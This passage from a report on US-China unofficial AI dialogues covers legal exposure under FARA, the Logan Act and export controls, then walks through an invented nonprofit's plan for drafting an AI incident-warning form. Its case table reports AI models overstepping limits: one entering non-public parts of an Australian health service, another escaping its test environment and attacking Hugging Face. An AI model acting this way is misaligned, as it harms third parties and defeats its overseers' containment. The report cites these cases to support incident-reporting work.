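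US senators have also scrutinised several organisations connected with AI dialogues for reasons other than the dialogues themselves. In 2022 senators asked why Brookings had not registered under FARA over money from Qatar, according to ICNL's *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*. Senator Ted Cruz later raised FARA against the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Fynn Heide had worked, because it is British, had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco and had commented on American AI policy. In October 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to the Ford Foundation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, both early donors to the National Committee, about alleged funding of the Chinese Communist Party and its allies. A convener can therefore come under scrutiny because of its donors even if nobody objects to its meetings.

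### The defenders' reply

The three subpoenaed groups objected on legal grounds, including freedom of speech. The committee answered that the First Amendment does not "categorically shield" an organisation from Congress. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, reported that press freedom groups saw the BreakThrough subpoena as part of a "McCarthyite war on political dissent".

At a committee hearing in February, Democrats agreed that Congress should stop harmful foreign influence but accused Republicans of going only after progressive groups. They cited the aircraft that Trump had accepted from Qatar and money from Chinese-owned companies for his inauguration, according to The Star's *China and Trump targeted in House hearing on foreign influence*. These examples show that the committee was selective, as the 2018 inquiry into the NRDC arguably was, but they do not clear Singham's groups. The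 committee could treat groups equally by requiring the same disclosure from all of them. A bill that the House Ways and Means Committee approved by 23 votes to 18 would partly do this by requiring tax-exempt groups to report their total foreign donations, with a separate figure for China and other "countries of concern". An honest convener would lose little by reporting, and could show that it had received nothing from those countries.

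### David Sacks and the safety donors

American money can also damage a convener's legitimacy. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with more than $1 billion. Sacks relied on research by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced much of the funding for groups worried about AI to a few donors in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money. She identified Open Philanthropy, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, as by far the largest of these donors.

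Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI had enormous potential but also posed risks that "leaders across the political spectrum" recognised. It said it supported nonpartisan work on both the potential and the risks (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving later that month, for reasons unconnected with Sacks.

Sacks's main evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides their AI safety donors, and most Americans who dislike AI worry about jobs, cheating or bias rather than extinction. Sacks is also an investor who opposes strict regulation.

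Weiss-Blatt's finding about concentrated funding is harder to dismiss, because Open Philanthropy is also among the main donors to unofficial US-China research on AI. If one donor supports the American host, the researcher who writes the background paper and half the American guests, these people may all be independent and still look like a single faction. A senior official who distrusts that donor can distrust the whole dialogue without reading anything it produces. The donor's reply, however reasonable, cannot fix this, because a convener needs other donors to become less dependent on this one.

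### When a convener must register under FARA

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) dates from 1938, when Congress was worried about Nazi propaganda. It requires people who work for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department, disclose their payments and activities, and label the material they distribute, but it does not forbid the work itself. Wilfully failing to register can bring up to five years in prison.

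The term "foreign principal" covers foreign governments, universities, companies and foundations, as well as people who live abroad, even American citizens who have settled there. The definition of "political activities", quoted in the House Select Committee on China's letter, is just as broad. It covers anything meant to influence American officials, or "any section of the public", on domestic or foreign policy. The work of most conveners who publish recommendations on AI would meet this definition.

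Registration therefore depends mainly on whether the convener acts at the foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. Neither foreign money nor agreement with a foreign government makes an organisation an agent by itself. Courts have interpreted "request" as something between a command and a plea, which leaves considerable uncertainty.

If an American think tank holds a dialogue with a centre at Tsinghua, independently concludes that the two countries should share safety test results, and tells Congress so, it probably does not have to register as a foreign agent, even if Tsinghua welcomes the recommendation. It probably should register if the centre asks it to bring congressional aides to Beijing and persuade them to relax chip controls, and it does so. The Chinese reports about Heartland matter because of this distinction, though a Chinese organiser might exaggerate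 its own role.

One exemption covers people engaged only in "religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits", and would protect a seminar on how to test AI models. Under the Justice Department's regulations, it does not apply to anyone who also does political work for the foreign principal, so the think tank might lose it by lobbying for the seminar's conclusions at Tsinghua's request. Other exemptions cover some commercial work, lawyers representing clients in court, and some registered lobbyists, unless a foreign government is the main beneficiary of the lobbying. A convener who is unsure can ask the department for an opinion beforehand.

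In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. Her instruction makes it unlikely that the organiser of an AI workshop would go to prison, but it does not prevent a congressional inquiry, and a later attorney general could reverse it.

### The Logan Act

Critics of unofficial diplomacy often cite the Logan Act, as Eaton's critics did. The act prohibits US citizens from trying, without authorisation, to influence a foreign government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

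Read literally, the Logan Act could cover a retired diplomat who urges a Chinese official to accept an AI incident channel. But in more than two centuries prosecutors have obtained only two indictments, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. The first was against a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article. Many lawyers doubt that the law would survive a challenge, because it is vague and restricts speech. American officials have also used track-two talks, as Beran described. The act is mostly useful for making accusations, and a convener can weaken such an accusation by telling the State Department about its plans, as the NRDC did in 1986.

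### Export controls on what people say

Export controls are a more practical danger than the Logan Act, because the government does enforce them. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an American who explains a controlled chipmaking process to a Chinese engineer has exported it to China, even if the conversation takes place in San Francisco. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Separate State Department rules cover technical data about weapons and matter for dialogues on military AI.

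The Commerce Department's rules don't cover published information, so a scientist may discuss a published paper even with staff of an organisation on the Entity List. The rules also exempt the results of "fundamental research" if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. A university scientist's unpublished study of why models deceive their testers would usually qualify, but a company's secret method for training models might not.

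Presenting information at a conference can count as publication if the interested public can attend, but presenting it at an invitation-only meeting under the Chatham House Rule does not. Sanders's livestream was public, so nothing Xue and Zeng heard on it could cause this problem. In a closed meeting, a speaker who goes beyond published work has to know whether the subject is controlled. Details of advanced chips, some dangerous pathogens and some hacking tools are controlled, while principles of AI governance and most general discussion of safety testing are not. The tests that governments most want to discuss, which check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, come closest to the controlled subjects. A convener may need a lawyer to review the slides for that session, in addition to the antitrust advice it needs if competing companies attend.

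## How an independent organisation would set up a dialogue

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by mid-November neither had explained publicly what counts as an incident. Outside experts could help them decide. In the example that follows, a nonprofit called Halyard tries to bring American and Chinese experts together to draft a definition of a reportable incident and a standard form for warnings. Halyard is invented, and so are its plans, budget and guest list. It has six staff and good contacts in Washington, Beijing and Singapore.

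Much of Halyard's planning follows a guide for organisers that Guest and colleagues wrote in October 2023. The guide draws on Pugwash, on the 1975 Asilomar conference where scientists wrote safety rules for genetic engineering, and on handbooks for track-two diplomacy, which deal mostly with violent conflicts. The three had little experience of AI safety dialogues. They were also thinking mainly of technical experts discussing AI systems that escape human control, whereas Halyard wants to help with a government channel. Halyard therefore has to check their advice against what has happened since.

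### Choosing the topic

Halyard first decides which subjects to keep out of the dialogue's text. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal Bessent put to Chinese officials in September did not cover chip export controls. The official dialogue Bessent described in November includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Halyard leaves out both subjects, which will annoy some of its Chinese guests. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of four experts' reports, Graylin writes that the most frequent Chinese request at that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai was to take Chinese firms off American sanctions and export-control lists. Halyard will let people raise this request in the opening session but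 keep it out of the text.

For the rest of the agenda, Halyard can consult *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study of where the two countries already think alike. The researchers compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then independently judged how far the American and Chinese views overlapped, and discussed any disagreements.

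| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by attacking them; outside audits; licensing or registration; labelling AI-made content |
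| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosing information; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The topics with strong overlap are safe but rather bland, since everyone wants AI to be reliable. Incident reporting has no category of its own, and the closest one, disclosing information, shows weak overlap. If Halyard avoided every topic with weak overlap, it would have to give up its project. But weak overlap can mean that the two sides need to talk, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that dialogue is not necessarily most valuable where there is common ground. Halyard therefore expects its guests to disagree at first. It avoids privacy, liability and chip controls because it has no need to discuss them.

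Even moderate overlap can hide a large difference. In American documents, the question was how much an AI system would help someone build a chemical weapon. A Chinese state-linked testing programme treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. If a Chinese tester told an American colleague that a model had failed on chemicals, the American might think the model had given real help with a weapon when it had only discussed a banned subject.

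The study is also out of date. It uses documents collected in April 2024, and much of its American evidence came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. It recommended that governments discuss dangerous capabilities and misuse by non-state actors, and that track-two talks cover newer ideas, such as registering models that use more than a certain amount of computing power. Under that division, Halyard's topic belongs to governments, but the two governments have now created a channel and left the details open, so it makes sense for outsiders to prepare options.

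Halyard must also decide whether to start with misuse or loss of control. Graylin thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far in China, where regulators worry mostly about information security and political content. Proposals for joint action against "bad actors" who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons may do better. Graylin's impression comes largely from conversations around one conference, and two other contributors saw more change. Triolo thought Chinese thinking on safety had developed a great deal in a year. Loke pointed out that Xi had spoken of risks "internal" to AI systems as well as external ones.

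Halyard starts with criminals and terrorists and leaves loss of control for the second meeting. It also defines incidents by their effects. If an AI system has broken into a power company's computers, the company needs a warning whether a criminal directed the system or the system acted alone. This definition lets the experts agree on the warning without settling the meaning of "loss of control", a term the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries define differently.

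### Money and a counterpart

Halyard plans three meetings over 18 months. It budgets $200,000 for each, a little less than the Pentagon's nuclear talks cost, and another $600,000 for staff, interpreters and lawyers. A foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety offers the whole $1.2 million, and Halyard could start within a month. A government could pay instead, but it might stop, as the Pentagon did. AI companies could also pay, but they would have an interest in how much they must report.

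Guest and colleagues recommend foundations that people do not strongly associate with a political party or with a hard or soft line on the other country. The foundation offering to fund Halyard meets that test, but after David Sacks's attack on AI safety donors, it could still be a liability if it also funds half the participants. Halyard accepts $400,000 from the foundation, limits every other donor to the same amount and publishes the figures. Finding the other donors delays the first meeting by five months.

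Choosing a counterpart is harder. Tsinghua's security centre has the most experience, but it already works with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, and officials may learn little from hearing the same professors again. Concordia AI knows the technical subject and can speak more independently, but has less standing with ministries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology could get a draft to officials quickly through its ministry connections, but its staff might find it difficult to disagree with those officials.

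Halyard asks a university centre to be its main counterpart and Concordia to advise on technical questions. The written agreement lets each side choose its own participants and add topics, but neither may change the other's published account of the talks. Negotiating these terms takes two months. If the centre refuses the term on published accounts, Halyard should look for another partner, because it could not honestly call the results independent.

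### Where to meet

If Halyard met in Beijing, its Chinese partner would have to file the plans with the police and hold the money. In Washington, a visa delay could keep out half the Chinese team. Guest and colleagues suggest a neutral location that is comfortable and easy to reach, with time for meals and excursions. They mention Singapore and Switzerland because both have fairly good relations with the US and China.

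Singapore has since shown that a neutral host can involve people from both Chinese and American AI companies. Its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, was a main organiser of conferences on AI safety research in April 2025 and May 2026, each of which led to a document called the Singapore Consensus. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese organisations, four from American ones, and the rest from Singapore and Canada. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed as individuals. By contrast, the press reported no Chinese companies at the Geneva meetings of 2023.

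An invitation from Singapore's government is probably easier to defend at home than one from an American nonprofit. It also helped that the organisers covered only technical research, not AI policy research. They looked for "areas of mutual interest", where developers lose little by cooperating, and compared these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share although they compete. The writers drew on existing reports for their draft and revised it through several rounds of comments, so nobody had to negotiate a whole text in two days.

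The 2026 document lists shared incident reporting as a priority, which gives Halyard a respectable starting point. But it does not settle what each government should tell the other, because that is a question of policy. A host government also has its own aims. Singapore, for example, presents AI safety partly as a way to give businesses the confidence to adopt AI, and might not want to be associated with a proposal that annoyed Washington or Beijing.

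Halyard could ask the regulator to host its meetings, which would help attract companies but might limit the agenda to technical matters. It decides instead to rent rooms at a Singapore university and keep the regulator informed. It can then discuss policy, but it can't offer the official invitation that might have persuaded a cautious Chinese company to send someone.

### Choosing participants

Halyard invites nine Americans, nine Chinese and six people from other countries. Guest and colleagues think that including other countries makes a meeting feel less like a contest, and Singapore's experience supports this. But they also found that, apart from the United States and China, India was the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that was not a clear American ally. If Halyard filled the six places by expertise alone, 15 of the 24 participants might come from the United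 States and its allies. So it invites two people from Singapore, two from India, one from Brazil and one from Britain, and accepts that some of them will know less about frontier AI.

The guide recommends mainly technical experts for talks about AI systems escaping control, but Halyard needs a wider mix. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where people often have either the skill to test AI models or the power to make decisions, but not both. Each team of nine therefore has four people who test models or respond to cyberattacks, two biosecurity specialists and three former officials. One of the Americans is a retired officer who doubts that China would use the channel honestly. Including this officer will make agreement harder, but critics will find it harder to dismiss the result as the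 work of people who already trusted each other.

Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers consider leaving out researchers who work on the most capable models, unless the dialogue particularly needs them. This one does, because AI companies' security staff often learn about incidents first. Halyard includes one security employee from an American developer and one from a Chinese developer among the 24, and asks them for facts but no commitments. Including only one American company also avoids gathering American competitors in a private room.

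Halyard replaces about a third of the participants between meetings. Keeping the same people builds trust, but new participants bring missing expertise and carry the discussion to more institutions.

### Three ways the talks could do harm

The guide identifies three main dangers. The first is that talking about AI's risks makes people more interested in its power. An official who hears that a model could disable a country's electricity grid may decide that his own country needs such a model first. Guest and colleagues had seen this reaction. They suggest facilitators keep bringing the discussion back to safety and spend little time on military uses, where each side tends to see the other's gain as its own loss.

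This danger is probably smaller now, because both governments already know that AI is powerful. The advice about military topics also looks too cautious, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have found some common ground on military AI. But nobody has measured whether their talks also made anyone more eager to pursue military AI, so the concern in the guide could still be partly right. Halyard lets participants discuss accidents involving military systems if they are relevant to a warning, but not how to build or use such systems.

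The talks could also harm the people who attend them. An American may look disloyal for meeting Chinese experts, and officials may think that private citizens are making foreign policy. The guide recommends inviting people with varied views of the other country, making it clear that everyone speaks only for themselves, and keeping the discussion to AI. It also says that explaining the value of such talks will often be enough to answer critics, but the reaction to Senator Sanders's panel suggests otherwise. Halyard gives each participant a page explaining who paid, who chose the topics and which governments knew, which helps them answer questions quickly but will not satisfy a determined opponent.

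Finally, experts might share knowledge that helps others to build more powerful AI. Guest and colleagues want organisers to ban technical specifics and choose participants who will respect the ban. They also warn against exaggerating this risk, because researchers who want to share a discovery can publish it, and those who want to keep secrets will be careful anyway.

A related danger is more serious in talks about incidents. The think tank IAPS calls it "unintended capabilities disclosure", which means revealing AI capabilities that a country's government wanted to keep secret. Suppose an American says that a model found 40 unknown weaknesses in the software of a power grid. Her Chinese colleagues now know roughly what the model can do and that the grid may be vulnerable, even though she hasn't explained how to build such a model. Halyard therefore allows the experts to discuss only published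 or invented incidents. This rule also reduces the risk of breaking export-control or secrecy laws, but it excludes the most recent and perhaps most instructive cases.

### Telling the governments

Halyard could ask both governments for permission, inform them or keep quiet. Secrecy would not work for long, and the guide advises against trying to hide participants' names from governments. Asking permission would give officials a veto and make the project look like theirs.

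Halyard writes to the Treasury and the State Department six weeks before the first meeting, enclosing the agenda and the list of donors, and states that it is not asking for approval. The Chinese centre informs its own authorities. An American official might ask in response for an extra session on cyberattacks by the Chinese state. Halyard should refuse if the session would wreck the talks. Either way, it should keep a record of the request and its answer, to help show later who controlled the agenda.

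### Confidentiality

The guide recommends the Chatham House Rule for what people say, and leaves open whether to publish who attended. Secrecy makes it easier for some people to come and speak freely, but publishing well-known names makes the results more credible. As a compromise, the guide suggests that organisers name only the participants who agree, and say that the list includes only those people.

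A dialogue can work by issuing public statements, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety has done, or by keeping its talks private, as Brookings and Tsinghua have done. Journalists attended the Asilomar conference, and its main organiser thought their presence made the rules look less like they came from a secret meeting.

Halyard chooses the compromise and will probably publish about 15 of the 24 names. Some readers will wonder whether the others are officials, so Halyard states that no serving official attended. It also warns participants that it can't promise complete secrecy, because a court or a congressional committee could demand its records. Its staff write down proposals and decisions but not who made each remark. This protects the participants but will make it harder to show later how an idea spread.

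### Language and running the meetings

The two governments use different names for what the channel covers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes "SI incidents" from the American text and "AI incidents" from the Chinese text. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general, but Casper and Mindermann define artificial superintelligence as AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. An engineer who applied their definition to the American text would conclude that the channel did not cover today's models.

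Halyard could hold the talks in English, which would save money but exclude some good Chinese experts and tire others. Ordinary interpreters might confuse "safety" with "security", because Chinese uses the same word for both. Guest and colleagues recommend shared glossaries and interpreters who know the subject. The Brookings and Tsinghua experience supports their advice about glossaries, though two sets of definitions may be more realistic than one. Halyard pays for simultaneous interpretation, because pausing after each sentence for the interpreter would use up nearly half the meeting. It asks the experts to define only the ten or so words on the warning form. A translator who has not seen the English version then translates the Chinese version back into English, so that the experts can look for differences.

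A facilitator can also point out when people misunderstand each other. The guide repeats an example from the track-two specialist Peter Jones, who chaired a meeting where each side thought its own politics were messy and the other side's orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. Jones pointed this out and the talks moved on. When the whole group is stuck, a facilitator can hand the problem to a few people with the same job. Jones suggests, for instance, that Indian and Pakistani submariners might settle something their colleagues could not. Halyard plans to do this with people who respond to cyberattacks.

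### Writing the warning form

Halyard could end the dialogue with private advice to officials, a public statement that everyone signs, or a draft that records disagreements. A signed statement would attract the most attention, but participants would remove whatever they could not agree on. Halyard chooses the draft because officials will want to know exactly where the two sides differ.

A proposal from the 2026 Shanghai conference is a useful model for the draft. Graylin heard participants at a session there argue that the countries needed only a shared list of incident types, a standard form and agreed levels of seriousness, not the same laws. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules and signals for avoiding dangerous encounters while remaining rivals.

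The experts start by testing possible rules on four cases. EconoTimes reports the first, Graylin and colleagues describe the second, and the last two are invented.

| Case | For a warning | Against a warning |
|---|---|---|
| In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health statistics. | The model might do the same to a Chinese system. | The service was Australian, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. |
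| An OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. | Chinese developers also publish models there, and a Chinese model helped with the defence. | Both companies are American. |
| Criminals use a Chinese model to shut down a hospital's computers in Ohio. | Patients are in danger, and Chinese authorities may be able to help find the criminals. | The warning may reveal how China monitors its models' users. |
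| Tests show that an unreleased American model can design a dangerous virus. | Chinese models may soon be able to do the same. | The warning would reveal what the model can do. |

The Ohio case is the easiest because the harm has already crossed a border. In the two OpenAI cases, the question is whether governments should warn each other about something that could happen again elsewhere. Bessent's original proposal was limited to incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*), but the published agreement has no such limit.

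A very broad rule would make the channel less useful. Suppose each government recorded 200 AI incidents a year, of which four were dangerous to the other country. If it reported all 200, 196 of the warnings would be unimportant, and the officials receiving them might stop paying attention. If it reported only incidents that had already caused deaths, most warnings would come too late. Halyard's experts propose that a government warn the other when an AI system has entered or disrupted an essential service in the other country, or is likely to within days. This rule covers the Ohio hospital but neither of the OpenAI cases. Some of the Americans want to include escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the draft records the disagreement.

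The virus case shows why the experts base their rule on events rather than on what a model can do. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models' hacking abilities before release, and the test is to be secret, according to Asia Society. American officials could hardly ask China to report every model that crossed a threshold they would not reveal. The drawback is that the first warning about a dangerous model may come only after someone has misused it.

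The experts also have to decide what a warning should contain. EconoTimes cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack. The draft asks for information the other side can check and use, such as the addresses of the computers sending the harmful traffic, because a government that had launched an attack could simply deny causing the incident. The receiving country can block those addresses even if it does not believe the rest of the message. A first warning would be due within 24 hours and a fuller one within a week.

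### Briefing officials

Halyard could brief one powerful official, brief many agencies or publish the draft. Bessent is the obvious choice in Washington because the president has put him in charge of the talks, but Asia Society points out that his small staff does not usually work on AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, has more experience of testing advanced models than any other part of the government, but it cannot order companies to do anything. If Halyard briefed only the Treasury, a technical mistake might go unnoticed, and if it briefed only the testing centre, nobody there could adopt the draft.

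China has a similar problem. The internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military all have some responsibility for AI, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier AI. The Chinese centre suggests starting with the foreign ministry and the economic planning agency. Halyard has to rely on this advice and cannot attend all the briefings.

The two organisations give officials in both capitals the same text in the same week, so that neither government thinks the other saw it first. Halyard also briefs career officials in Washington, because they may still be in their posts after the next election. The Geneva channel of 2024 did not continue after the change of administration, which Asia Society blames mainly on the channel's reliance on diplomats and White House staff without technical expertise or authority over frontier models. The extra briefings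 take three months, and someone will probably leak the draft, so Halyard plans to publish it soon afterwards, with a note of which proposals the experts rejected.

### When to stop

Before the first meeting, Halyard agrees with its donors and the Chinese centre that the dialogue will end after 18 months unless both sides want to continue. It also says at the outset that it will stop sooner if the governments publish a workable definition of their own, if a donor or government tries to control the text, if attending puts someone at risk of arrest, or if two meetings in a row produce no change to the draft.

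The list does not include a slow official process, because Asia Society expects the governments to need at least one to two years to build the arrangements around their dialogue, and silence after six months would mean little. Halyard promises its donors only a tested draft and briefings, to avoid the disappointment that ended the Pentagon's nuclear talks.

If the dialogue stopped, the experts would soon lose touch, and officials might need them in a later crisis. So Halyard sets aside $30,000 for two online calls in the year after the last meeting. The donors also agree to pay the staff for three months after the dialogue ends, whatever the reason, so that nobody has to recommend another meeting to keep their job.
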